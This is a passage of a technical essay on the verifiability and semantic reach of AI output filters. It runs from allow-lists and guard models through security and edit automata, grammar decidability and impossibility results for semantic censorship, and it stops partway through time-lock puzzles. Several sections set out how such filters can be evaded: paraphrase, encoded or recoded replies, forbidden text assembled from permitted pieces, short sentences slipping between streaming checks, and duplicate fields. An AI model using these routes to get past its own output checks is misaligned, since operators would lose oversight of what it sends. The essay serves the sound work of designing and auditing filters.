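# Verifiability and Semantic Reach in AI Output Filters

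## What output filters do and what it means to verify one

An output filter passes, blocks or alters what an AI system produces before anyone or anything else receives it. Companies put these filters around chatbots, coding assistants and agents (systems that take actions as well as write text) because the language models inside these products sometimes generate things their operators do not want to send. The filter acts at the output boundary, the point where an output leaves the system.

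Unwanted output can look ordinary. In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt bought two tickets relying on the chatbot's advice, and the airline argued that it could not be liable for information its chatbot had provided. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02. The chatbot's reply was polite, grammatical and on topic, and nothing in its wording showed that it was false.

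### The filter as a function

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper on the limits of what they call censorship, give a definition that fits most designs. Take an alphabet Σ of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model emits one at a time. Write Σ* for the set of all strings that those tokens can form, and P for the subset that the operator permits. The filter is a function f:

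f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise.

Here x′ is a safe replacement that also belongs to P, such as "I am unable to answer". Nothing outside P can therefore leave the system, provided that the program testing for membership works. Commercial filters work the same way. AWS's *Create your guardrail* requires every guardrail in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, to have at least one filter and a message to show in place of blocked text. The hard parts of building such a filter are choosing P and telling whether a given string belongs to it.

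A filter can err by blocking a permissible output (a false positive) or by passing an impermissible one (a false negative).

Glukhov and colleagues also distinguish syntactic constraints, which concern the string itself (it must not contain any ethnic slurs), from semantic constraints, which concern its content (it must not explain how to do something harmful). Explicit rules enforce syntactic constraints. The simplest rule is a list. An allow-list passes only the outputs it lists or describes and blocks all others, while a blocklist does the reverse. A regular expression is a compact pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, `^@[a-zA-Z0-9_]+$` matches any username that starts with @ and continues with letters, digits or underscores. A formal grammar is a finite set of rules that defines exactly which strings are valid, and it can describe nested structures such as a programming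 language. A schema does a similar job for data. JSON is a common text format for data with named fields, and *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, says that a JSON schema is meant to "describe and constrain other JSON documents".

Semantic constraints usually require a learned classifier. This is either a model trained on examples or a general model given instructions, and it scores a text as permitted or not. When a language model does this for another model's inputs or outputs, developers call it a guard model. Operators can buy both sorts of filter in one product. AWS, for example, offers one with exact-match word filters, custom regular expressions, detectors for categories such as hate and violence, and "automated reasoning checks" against logical rules.

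### One promise in three wordings

*trajectory-judge (2026)*, a study of AI models that grade the work of other AI systems, sets out eight rules for an agent handling refunds at an online retailer. One is that the agent must refund exactly the amount an eligibility check authorised, which can be enforced by comparing two numbers. Another is that it must assert only what its observations support, and enforcing that requires understanding the reply.

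Imagine a shop with an assistant of this kind. The shop wants the assistant to promise a refund only where it has authorised one, and the model might word the promise in any of these ways:

1. "We will refund your order in full."
2. "You will get all your money back."
3. "Every penny you paid is on its way home."

All three replies are good if the shop has authorised the customer's refund, but they repeat Air Canada's mistake if the customer's return period ended last month.

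The shop considers four filters. Filter (a) is an allow-list of twenty approved replies, including the first wording. Filter (b) is a blocklist of phrases such as "will refund" and "full refund". Filter (c) is a JSON schema with three fields: an action (refund, escalate or reply), an amount between 0 and 200 dollars, and a free-text note to the customer. Filter (d) is a learned classifier that takes the reply and the order record and scores whether the reply promises more than the record supports.

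| Wording | (a) Approved replies | (b) Banned phrases | (c) JSON schema | (d) Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We will refund your order in full." | passes | blocks | passes, as a note | depends on the score |
| "You will get all your money back." | blocks | passes | passes, as a note | depends on the score |
| "Every penny you paid is on its way home." | blocks | passes | passes, as a note | depends on the score |

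Rewording causes opposite errors in the two lists. The allow-list blocks the second and third wordings even when the refund is genuine, so the customer with a valid claim gets "I am unable to answer". The blocklist lets the same two wordings through to the customer with no claim. Both lists also go wrong even without rewording, because the first wording is true for one customer and false for the other. The allow-list can therefore send an approved reply to the wrong person, and the blocklist can stop a true one.

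Programmers met this asymmetry long before chatbots, when checking what users type into software. MDN's *Input validation*, part of a reference work for web developers, shows two ways to write a check that accepts numbers from 0 to 10. The allow-list version accepts an input if it is at least 0 and at most 10, and the denylist (another name for a blocklist) version rejects an input if it is below 0 or above 10. The two versions agree on ordinary numbers, but not on the word "banana". In JavaScript, every comparison between that word and a number is false, so the allow-list version rejects it and the denylist version accepts it. MDN recommends allow-lists because they reject by default any input their author failed to consider.

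A blocklist catches only what its author thought to include. MITRE's *CWE-184*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers incomplete lists of this kind. Its examples include a filter that removed "script" but not "SCRIPT", and another that blocked web addresses beginning with "http" and "https" but not "ftp". In a more recent case, the developers of a text-generation service left the backslash off their list, which let attackers delete arbitrary files on Windows machines. MITRE advises against relying on such lists alone. Natural language leaves far more room for omissions than these character-level cases. The manual page *Denied words*, for a commercial chatbot filter, explains that a ban on "crypto" catches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "cryptography" or "encrypt", and recommends a topic or category filter for broader coverage.

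The errors also differ in how soon people notice them. Customers complain when an assistant keeps failing to answer, but a false promise of money looks like good service until someone tries to collect it.

The schema stops a different set of mistakes. It guarantees that the action is one of three and that the amount stays within 200 dollars, and a developer could tighten it for each request by setting the minimum and the maximum both to the authorised sum. Some systems enforce a schema while the model writes, by removing at each step the tokens that cannot lead to a valid output, a technique called constrained decoding. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the guide to one such feature, promises replies that always fit the developer's schema, apart from refusals and replies cut off at a length limit. It also warns that the results "can still contain mistakes". In the shop's case the model could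 set the action to "escalate" and the amount to zero, then write "Every penny you paid is on its way home" in the note. The object is valid. (MDN calls range checks "semantic validation", but the term there refers to the permitted values of a field and has nothing to do with what a sentence means.)

Only the classifier has a chance of treating the three wordings alike, and it may not. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models on rewordings of the same reply. One example pair consists of two refusals. A guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. With the cut-off at 0.5, that filter passes the first refusal and blocks the second. Pinneri and Louizos state what a perfect filter would do. If G is the guard model, a₀ the original reply and a₁, a₂ and so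 on its paraphrases, then

label(G(aᵢ)) = label(G(a₀)) for every i.

This is a strict form of semantic reach, which is how consistently a filter judges different wordings of the same meaning. None of the six models met it. A small language model rather than a person checked most of the paraphrases, so some of the measured inconsistency may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. This is less likely to explain the pair of refusals.

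### Four strengths of assurance

A filter is verifiable to the extent that anyone can establish what it will do on every output it covers, whether by inspection, exhaustive checking or proof. If the shop's manager asked how anyone knows that a filter works, they could get four different answers.

The weakest assurance for an explicit rule, such as a list of banned phrases, is that anyone can read it. Reading takes little effort and catches gross errors, but readers miss some errors, and they miss more as rules get more complex. MDN warns that regular expressions are hard to get right. A reader would also need to know from the code whether matching ignores capitals and punctuation, because the list doesn't show this.

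Checking every case gives stronger assurance. The manager can review twenty replies in a few minutes and reject any that would cause trouble. Glukhov and colleagues propose a more flexible version, in which the permitted outputs are templates with slots for details such as names and dates. The set of templates stays small enough to check in full, and ordinary software fills the slots from restricted options. The researchers accept that this filter refuses many safe strings. A complete check is also possible for two fields of the schema, the amount and the action. An amount in whole cents has 20,001 possible values, and with three actions that makes 60,003 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. The note has too many possible forms to check this way, since 200 characters drawn from the 95 printable characters of a basic keyboard can be arranged in about 10³⁹⁵ ways.

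If someone proves that a checking program accepts a string only if it fits the schema, that theorem covers every possible note, even though nobody has looked at any of them. Whether a reliable checking program can exist depends on the rule, a question that the theory of computation studies under the name decidability. A theorem adds little when the cases are few enough to check completely, so it is mainly useful for sets too large to list.

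The usual assurance for a learned classifier is an error rate measured on a sample. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 filters from 17 developers on texts with known labels. The test set for model outputs held 1,000 harmful exchanges and 300 benign ones. On content moderation, the best systems detected 93 to 96% of the harmful material. Waibl and colleagues repeated the tests five times and gave a 95% interval for each rate, but the interval applies only to texts like those in the test. They made the harmful requests behind those exchanges unambiguous and left out borderline material, which a real service will encounter.

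Samples also reveal little about rare failures. If a shop draws 300 replies at random from its traffic and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. At ten thousand replies a day, a 1% error rate would mean a hundred bad replies. This bound doesn't apply to a customer who tries different wordings until one works, because those attempts aren't a random sample of the traffic.

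### A correct filter for the wrong rule

All of these methods compare a filter with a specification, the exact statement of the property that a proof or test is meant to establish. The specification may itself be wrong, so software engineers distinguish verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is right. Lecture slides from UC Irvine, which take their definitions from a 1984 article by B. W. Boehm, summarize verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" NASA's software handbook similarly describes validation as making sure that the right behaviors have been defined.

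The shop's allow-list makes no errors by its own specification. "You will get all your money back" is not one of the twenty replies, so the filter is correct to block it. The block counts as a false positive only when someone compares the list with what the shop wants its customers to hear. The blocklist also meets its specification when it passes the third wording. Suppose Air Canada had put its chatbot behind a filter with a proof that only approved replies could leave, and the 90-day sentence had been one of those replies. The proof would have been valid, and the airline would still have owed the money. Glukhov and colleagues point out more generally that a string can satisfy every syntactic criterion and still be semantically impermissible.

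A classifier still has this difficulty, but in a different place. Its specification might be "promises no refund that the record does not support", which is close to what the shop wants, but nobody has written it in a form that a proof could use. In practice, a test set of examples labelled by human judgment stands in for the specification.

In the refund shop, semantic reach falls as verifiability rises. The manager can check the twenty replies completely, but they cover only one wording of the promise. The classifier may recognise all three wordings, but its reliability can only be given as a percentage. This trade-off may be unavoidable, so that no filter can both judge the meaning of free text and come with a guarantee. Glukhov and colleagues argue for something close to this, at least against a determined user and a capable model. Or better design may reduce the trade-off. Pinneri and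 Louizos trained their guard models to score paraphrases alike and cut the variability by about 58%, which improves reach but doesn't guarantee the score of the next paraphrase. Templates with slots let a fully checkable filter allow a wider range of replies. It is still unclear how far these two approaches can reduce the trade-off, and whether some of it will remain under any design.

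## Which rules a checker can enforce and an auditor can prove

Even a rule that concerns only the form of an output may not give a guarantee. The program that applies the rule may have to act before it has enough information, and an auditor may have no way to prove what the rule permits. Computer scientists established both limits long before chatbots had output filters.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

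*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that intercept each step of a program before it happens and either allow it or halt the program. In a chatbot, a step might be a chunk of text or a request to pay out money. The monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do next or would have done with a different input.

A monitor like this has to judge each run on its own. It has to reject a bad beginning even if a later step would have put things right, because the program might stop before taking that step. It also has to reject every bad run after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties: they require that some bad thing never happens. If P is the set of acceptable runs, then P is a safety property when, for every run σ outside P, there is a number i such that

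σ[..i]τ is outside P for every continuation τ.

Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. Every violation therefore appears within a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo it. Schneider proved that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties.

The refund shop's blocklist is a safety property, because once a reply contains "will refund", no further words can remove it. "Every customer with an authorised refund eventually hears about it" is not a safety property, because however long the assistant has stayed silent, its next message might tell the customer. Schneider gives a similar example from online commerce. A monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, and a seller who stops has broken no rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety methods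 for AI agents, reports the same gap in current tools, where blocking unsafe actions one by one does not ensure that the agent completes its task safely.

Some safety properties are also unenforceable, because a monitor cannot stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues therefore separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can prevent the login, but it cannot enforce delivery within three time units of a request, because the violation occurs when the clock ticks. Basin and colleagues proved that a halting monitor can enforce a policy if and only if every violation happens at a preventable action, a program can decide which beginnings of an execution are acceptable, and doing nothing is acceptable.

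### A security automaton for refunds

Schneider's blueprint for such a monitor is a security automaton, a machine that moves between states as the program takes steps and halts the program when a step has no permitted move. Suppose the refund shop wants its assistant to pay only the amount that the eligibility check has authorised, and to pay it only once. The automaton needs this table:

| Current state | Check authorises *a* | Assistant pays *b* | Assistant sends a message |
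|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | go to "*a* owed" | halt | stay |
| *x* owed | go to "*a* owed" | if *b* = *x*, go to "Nothing owed"; otherwise halt | stay |

Suppose the check authorises $45, and the assistant tells the customer and then pays the $45. The payment returns the automaton to "Nothing owed", so if the assistant tries to pay another $45, the automaton halts it before the money leaves. Amounts from one cent to $200 require 20,001 states, including "Nothing owed", so a programmer would store the amount in a variable instead of drawing them all.

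The automaton works only if it receives every relevant step and the assistant cannot tamper with it. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule's author has to find them all. If the shop's assistant can also issue gift cards, and the rule's author hasn't counted that as paying, the rule in the table above won't stop the assistant from issuing them.

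The shop could add a column for promises, so that the assistant may promise a refund only while one is owed. The table would stay just as simple, but something would have to recognize "Every penny you paid is on its way home" as a promise. Ray (2026) describes the same problem in *What Can Be Enforced?*, using an assistant that handles email and payments. Counters and records are enough to enforce a daily cap on transfers, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access. But a ban on emailing personal data to strangers depends on whether a text contains personal data, and only a fallible judge can decide that. Ray proves exactly which policies a gate can enforce, assuming the judge's answers are correct.

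In one of Ray's experiments, a gate used a small language model to judge the actions of an agent under attack. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but the gate blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

### Monitors that hold text back

Halting a reply partway can do damage. Suppose one of the shop's approved replies is "We will refund your order in full once we receive the parcel", and a monitor compares the assistant's words with the approved list as they stream to the customer. The assistant writes "We will refund your order in full" and then departs from the list. The monitor halts it, but the customer has already received an unconditional promise of a refund. This allow-list is not a safety property, because it accepts the complete reply but not its beginning.

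Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied a stronger monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress steps and insert its own. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run unchanged if the run already obeys the policy. A monitor that blocks everything is sound but not transparent. An edit automaton can enforce the shop's allow-list by holding the words until they form a complete approved reply, then releasing them together.

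If every run is finite, an edit automaton can enforce any policy that permits doing nothing, provided a program can decide whether a complete run complies. This greatly widens the range of rules that can be enforced on chatbots, because their replies all end. A filter that holds each reply until it is finished can enforce any such policy on a single reply, but the customer has to wait.

Agents that run indefinitely are harder to control. Ligatti and colleagues show that edit automata can then enforce renewal properties, under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when it passes through infinitely many acceptable points. "Close every case you open" is not a renewal property. An assistant that always opens a new case before closing the last one may eventually close every case without ever having them all closed at once, so the monitor would never reach a point where it could safely release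 anything.

Holding back an action also requires that the action can wait. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, let the program read the reply and then decide whether to send it. Ray makes the same point about payments. An edit automaton can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by delaying the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate cannot enforce this rule if it must allow or refuse each irreversible payment immediately.

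The filter function that Glukhov and colleagues define is a simple edit automaton, which suppresses a forbidden reply and inserts a safe one. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes an asynchronous mode that sends chunks to the user immediately, scans them in the background, and blocks later chunks if it finds a problem. This is weaker than Schneider's monitor, which checks each step before it happens, because the offending chunk may already be on the customer's screen. The mode also cannot mask sensitive information, presumably because masking has to happen before the text is sent. Chunk size matters too, because a short forbidden sentence can fit between two checks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives 50 characters as the default interval for checking an agent's streamed reply, and "Every penny you paid is on its way home." is 40 characters long.

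*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a streaming filter that checks each chunk before releasing it. Each rule is a pair of regular patterns, and the filter blocks a reply once both patterns have appeared anywhere in it. One example pairs the whole words "color" and "shape" and sends the text in four chunks: "color", "s ", "color " and "shape". After the first chunk, the filter has a provisional match, which it drops when the second chunk turns the word into "colors". The third chunk gives a firm match because a space follows "color". The filter then withholds "shape", even though the next chunk could have turned it into "shapes".

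Frost proved that this filter always makes the same decision as one that rescans the entire text at each chunk, however the text is divided. Tests on 101,653 cases with the production rules found no differences. Frost's company develops the product, and nobody outside it had repeated the tests. The guarantee covers the listed patterns but not paraphrases of them. The customer also keeps any text the filter released before the block.

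### Rules that compare several runs

Some policies concern what a reader can infer, and a checker cannot tell from a single output whether it breaks them. Suppose a shop flags some customers as likely fraudsters and wants to keep the flag secret. If its assistant tells flagged customers "Please allow ten working days" and tells everyone else five, the ten-day reply reveals the flag, even though it looks harmless on its own.

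An information-flow policy rules this out by comparing runs. A strict version, called noninterference, requires that for any two runs r₁ and r₂,

if public(r₁) = public(r₂), then output(r₁) = output(r₂),

where public(r) is everything about the run that the customer may know. (If the model picks its words at random, the comparison is between the probabilities of each output.) Schneider points out that this is a condition on a whole set of runs, so a monitor that watches one run cannot enforce exactly this policy.

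Blocking outputs can even create a leak. If the assistant chooses between five and ten days at random for every customer, the answer reveals nothing about flags. But if a filter then blocks the ten-day answer for unflagged customers, anyone who receives it can infer that they have a flag. By contrast, a monitor can't violate a safety property by removing runs.

A monitor can enforce a stricter rule in place of the original. In Schneider's example, the monitor halts any program that tries to send a message after reading a file. The shop's version would stop the assistant from sending anything once it had read the fraud flag, including replies unrelated to fraud.

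Newer systems for AI agents attach labels to data to make this less blunt. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing long-running agents, explains that confidentiality labels track how sensitive information is, and integrity labels track how far to trust it. FIDES, one such system, gives the model's working context the combined label of everything the model has read. Labels that can only get stricter can leave an agent unable to continue. *APPA* (2026) tries to solve this problem by adding ways to recover. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agent programs, points out that the confidentiality guarantee of FIDES doesn't cover what a program reveals through its choices. For example, a program that reads the fraud flag and then picks one of two harmless templates copies no secret data, but its choice still reveals the flag.

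An output filter that receives only the finished text has no labels to check. *APPA* therefore argues that content filters do not provide an end-to-end guarantee about information flow.

### What an auditor can ask of a grammar

An auditor wants to know what a rule permits across all possible outputs, before any are generated. The kind of grammar used to write the rule determines whether there is a general method for finding this out.

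A regular language, such as the usernames in the previous section, is one that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. To recognise a context-free language, the machine may also need a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. The stack lets it match brackets nested to any depth, as in JSON and most programming languages. A context-free language is deterministic if some machine with a stack can recognise it without guessing which move to make next.

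A question is decidable if some program always answers it correctly in a finite time. The table combines textbook results with those that Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, set out for security engineers:

| Question | Regular | Deterministic context-free | General context-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this output fit the grammar? | decidable | decidable | decidable |
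| Does the grammar avoid a given regular pattern? | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| Do two grammars permit the same outputs? | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Does one grammar permit only what another permits? | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |

The last row matters whenever someone edits a rule. Suppose the shop changes its message format and wants proof that the new version permits nothing the old one refused. If both versions allow unlimited nesting, no program can determine this for every pair of grammars, though the auditor may still find a proof for this pair. If the shop limits nesting to three levels and the rest of the format is regular, the whole format becomes regular and a program can always determine it.

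Sassaman and colleagues mistakenly state that every unambiguous grammar, meaning one that gives each string a single structure, is deterministic, which could mislead an auditor. Even-length palindromes, such as "abba", are a counterexample. They have an unambiguous grammar, but a machine reading from left to right has to guess where the middle is. Ruling out ambiguity is therefore not enough to put a format in the middle column.

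Rules about sequences of actions have a similar boundary. Basin and colleagues show that a program can determine whether a policy is enforceable if the policy is written as a finite-state machine, although the work may grow very quickly with the machine's size. If the policy also uses a stack, the question is undecidable. Ray asks whether a set of rules can ever block anything. This is undecidable if the rules use two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. It is decidable for spending caps, where each counter only rises and is compared with a fixed limit, because the analysis can treat all values above the limit as one. If a rule is an arbitrary program, no general method can prove what it accepts, by Rice's theorem.

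### Proving a limit on digits

Suppose the shop worries about leaking account numbers and wants proof that no reply can contain more than four digits in a row. Its assistant lists refunded items by a code and a whole-dollar amount, and puts bundles in square brackets. The grammar is:

- reply → "Refund: " list
- list → item, or item ", " list
- item → code amount, or "[" list "]"
- code → letter digit digit
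- amount → one, two or three digits

Bundles can contain bundles, so the grammar permits infinitely many replies and nobody can check them one by one. No rule in the grammar mentions more than three digits, so a reader might conclude that the limit holds.

The auditor starts with a machine that detects violations. It has states 0 to 5, which count the current run of digits. Each digit adds one and any other character resets the count to 0, but once the machine reaches state 5, it stays there. A reply breaks the limit exactly when the machine ends in state 5.

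The auditor then works out, for each part of the grammar, which states the machine can reach from each starting state. A code such as "B42" takes it from 0 to 2. An amount then adds one, two or three digits, so an item can end in state 3, 4 or 5. The audit has found a violation, because item B42 with a refund of $199 comes out as "B42199", which has five digits in a row.

The shop can fix this by putting a colon between code and amount. The calculation now gives:

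| Part | Example | Possible states afterwards, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| code | B42 | 2 |
| code and colon | B42: | 0 |
| item | B42:199 or [B42:199] | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| list | B42:199, [C07:5] | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| reply | Refund: B42:199, [C07:5] | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

An item contains a list and a list contains items, so the auditor repeats the calculation until it produces no new entries. The grammar has seven named parts (counting letter and digit) and the machine has 36 pairs of starting and finishing states, so there are at most 252 entries and the calculation must stop. State 5 never appears in the last row, which proves the limit for every reply, at any depth of nesting.

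The same method works for any context-free grammar and any regular pattern. The proof covers only the grammar, so the program that applies the grammar needs a separate proof, which a proof assistant such as Lean can check. The shop should also reconsider the rule it requested, because payment cards usually show their numbers in groups of four, and "4111 1111 1111 1111" never has more than four digits in a row.

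### When two programs read the same message

Filters often pass their output to other software, which must interpret it again. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argue in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011) that many security failures begin at this step. Their approach, language-theoretic security, treats a system's valid messages as a formal language. They advise designers to keep that language as simple as the job allows and to ensure that programs exchanging messages interpret them identically. Where security depends on two parsers (programs that work out a message's structure) agreeing, they recommend regular or deterministic context-free formats, because parser equivalence is decidable for those.

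Their main evidence comes from X.509, the format of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. An attacker who owned badguy.com could request a certificate for a name consisting of "www.paypal.com", a null character and ".badguy.com". The certificate authority read the whole name and treated it as belonging to badguy.com. Some browsers treated the null character as the end of the name and accepted the certificate as PayPal's. Parsers also handled certificates with several names differently. OpenSSL, a widely used security library, returned only the first name, while Internet Explorer accepted others.

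The refund shop could have the same problem with its JSON. Suppose the assistant produces an object with two "amount" fields, 0 and 200. If the filter checks the first and the payment program uses the second, the filter approves a $0 refund and the customer receives $200. Sassaman and colleagues describe real attacks like this on web forms, where the standards didn't define what a repeated field meant, so each program could handle it differently. The shop can prevent this by having the filter write a new message from the values it has checked and discard the original.

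Some filters use a weaker grammar than the program behind them. Several research tools, for example, approximated SQL, the standard database query language, with finite-state machines, which cannot match nested brackets. Sassaman and colleagues found four patterns that cause trouble for this approach in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a popular database, though one tool's developers had said such patterns did not occur in practice. Sassaman and colleagues' tool, Dejector, keeps only the rules of PostgreSQL's grammar that a set of known good queries needs. The filter then gives a query the same structure as the database does, but it works with only one version of the database's parser.

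Sassaman and colleagues go further and claim that a system whose inputs are hard to parse "cannot in practice be made secure". Their evidence doesn't fully support this. Undecidability rules out a method that works for all grammars, but two programs can still agree on a complex format if they share one parser. And the null-character attack worked because programmers followed different conventions for ending a string, which can happen even in the simplest format. A decidable format makes it possible to check whether two grammars agree, but developers still have to run that check.

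Simple formats also limit which rules a grammar can express. Fields that state the length of another field are common in network protocols, and they generally require a format more complex than context-free. A context-free grammar also cannot require two strings of unlimited length to match, so it cannot enforce a rule that the order number at the top of a message reappears at the bottom. Programmers usually write such checks in ordinary code that runs after parsing, and that code needs its own audit.

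The shop's free-text note can be at most 200 characters long, so the set of notes that would be true for a particular order is finite, and every finite set of strings is regular. In principle, a regular rule could therefore pass every true note and block every false one. But to write that rule, someone would first have to sort about 10³⁹⁵ possible notes into true and false.

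## Limits on judging the meaning of an output

Nobody can sort 10³⁹⁵ notes by hand, so the shop would need a general procedure for deciding whether any given note is permissible. Glukhov and colleagues argue that no such procedure can be fully reliable. Their argument has three parts, which rest on different assumptions and differ in strength.

### Outputs that are programs

Suppose the shop's assistant also writes short scripts for staff. Each script reads a refund claim and may approve it, and the filter should pass only scripts that never approve a claim above $200. This rule concerns what a script does when it runs, which is harder to check than whether the script contains the number 200.

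Rice's theorem, published in 1953, covers rules of this kind for Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. For a machine M, let L(M) be the set of inputs that M accepts. A rule about behaviour permits some of these sets and forbids others. If at least one machine obeys the rule and at least one breaks it, no algorithm can determine for every machine M, given its description, whether L(M) is permitted.

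The proof relies on the undecidability of the halting problem, which means that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose the shop had a perfect filter for its $200 rule. For any program Q, we could write a script that runs Q and, if Q stops, approves every claim. If Q stops, the script breaks the rule by approving claims above $200. If Q runs forever, the script approves nothing and obeys the rule. We could therefore use the filter to determine whether Q stops. Since no program can do this for every Q, the perfect filter cannot exist.

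Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can "universally determine the permissibility of text". This is correct if the text may include any program, but it doesn't mean that the permissibility of ordinary prose is undecidable. For example, a filter could judge every message to customers correctly and misjudge only scripts.

Glukhov and colleagues also concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, where outputs have a maximum length and computers have limited memory. A complete table of correct verdicts therefore exists for scripts, as it does for the shop's notes, but someone has to produce it. A checker could run each script until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, but a computer with one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so the task is possible in principle but takes too much computation in practice. Glukhov and colleagues point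 to malware detection, where a general method for verifying what programs do has proved difficult to build.

Rice's theorem also allows a cautious filter. The theorem rules out a filter that is right about every script, but the shop could pass only scripts it can prove safe. For example, it could ban loops and require each script to be a single comparison with a fixed limit. This filter would never pass a bad script, though it would block many good ones.

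### Outputs that a reader can decode

Glukhov and colleagues' central theorem applies to outputs of limited length, so it avoids the objection about finite sets. It starts from the idea that translation preserves meaning. If the shop forbids a false promise in English, it should also forbid the same promise in French to a customer who reads French.

Let Σⁿ be the set of all strings of at most n tokens, and let P be the subset that the filter permits. A recoding g turns each string in Σⁿ into a different string or leaves it alone, never gives two strings the same result, and has an inverse, g⁻¹, that recovers the original. The theorem needs three assumptions:

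- If x is impermissible, then g(x) is also impermissible for a reader who knows g⁻¹.
- The model can apply any recoding that a user describes to it.
- The reader may know any g⁻¹, and the filter has no information about which.

It follows that P is either empty or the whole of Σⁿ, so the filter must block everything or pass everything.

To see why, suppose the shop permits "Your parcel arrived on Tuesday" and forbids "Every penny you paid is on its way home". Let g swap these two sentences and leave every other string unchanged. The parcel sentence might then be the recoded promise, and the reader might know how to decode it. By the first assumption, the filter must treat the parcel sentence as impermissible, but the shop permits it. The same argument works for any permitted string and any forbidden one, so no filter can have both.

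The first assumption also separates semantic from syntactic censorship. A ban on the word "refund" doesn't extend to a coded message in which the word never appears, so the theorem doesn't apply to syntactic rules.

The proof treats any reply that might be harmful as harmful. A filter that must never make a mistake has to do the same, but a filter that may make a few can take into account how likely the recoding is. Nearly every customer would take the sentence about the parcel literally.

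The swap also puts the forbidden content in the code rather than in the reply. To decode "Your parcel arrived on Tuesday" as a promise of money, a customer must already have the text of that promise, so they learn only which of two known sentences the model meant. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely know the forbidden answer in advance, and so would need a recoding that works on any text. A simple recoding of this kind turns prose into gibberish, which a filter could block without decoding it.

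The assumption about the model's ability was doubtful in 2024. In the researchers' trial, GPT-4-turbo wrote mostly readable text in one well-known letter code but produced nonsense in a close variant. Models have become far more capable since, and a model with a code interpreter can leave the recoding to ordinary software, so difficulty with encoding now gives filters little protection. More encouragingly, GPT-4 recognised the coded text in the trial as dangerous when GPT-3.5 did not, which suggests that a capable filter can decode some of what a capable model encodes.

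Most importantly, the filter in the theorem receives only the reply. A user has to describe the recoding to the model somewhere, usually in the prompt, and a filter that also receives the prompt may find it there. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict impossibility result would not apply to such a filter, and some commercial classifiers do read both the prompt and the reply. But the filter still has to understand the prompt, and if the prompt contains a program, Rice's theorem is again an obstacle.

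### Permissible replies that add up

Suppose the shop never wants to disclose a customer's full address. One reply mentions the town, another the street, and a third the house number. The filter passes all three because each is permissible on its own, but anyone who combines them can work out the full address.

Glukhov and colleagues describe the general case as w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), where w is an impermissible text, the e's are permissible pieces, and S is the structure that joins them. Every text can be split into permissible pieces if the pieces are small enough, because a filter that blocked individual letters would stop the model from writing anything. This argument doesn't depend on a secret code, and it applies to both syntactic and semantic filters, even if the filter reads the prompts.

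A ban on disclosing all three parts of the address is a safety property, so a filter that records every reply can enforce it by withholding the last part. This fails if the parts come from separate accounts, or from models run by different companies, because no single filter then has the whole record. The shop also cannot check every combination of replies in advance. Just twenty approved replies can form 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, sequences of ten.

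The risk of someone assembling a forbidden text from permitted pieces depends on how much the pieces add to what that person already knows. The letters of the alphabet are pieces of every forbidden text, but anyone who can put them in the right order already knows the text. With larger pieces, the reader still has to know the structure and which pieces to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the practical risk must be judged case by case. If the replies go to an email program instead of a person, the program may be unable to join them.

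### Content locked behind computation

The recoding theorem depends on a reader who has a key that the filter lacks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a key. In its construction, anyone can recover the hidden content with enough computation, but the filter has to decide before it could finish that computation.

They use time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares a puzzle of this kind to a box that nobody can open until a set time has passed. The sender can lock the box quickly, but opening it takes a long chain of steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so running more computers in parallel doesn't help.

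In the original design, the sender multiplies two secret primes p and q to get n, picks a random number r, and publishes n and r. The solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

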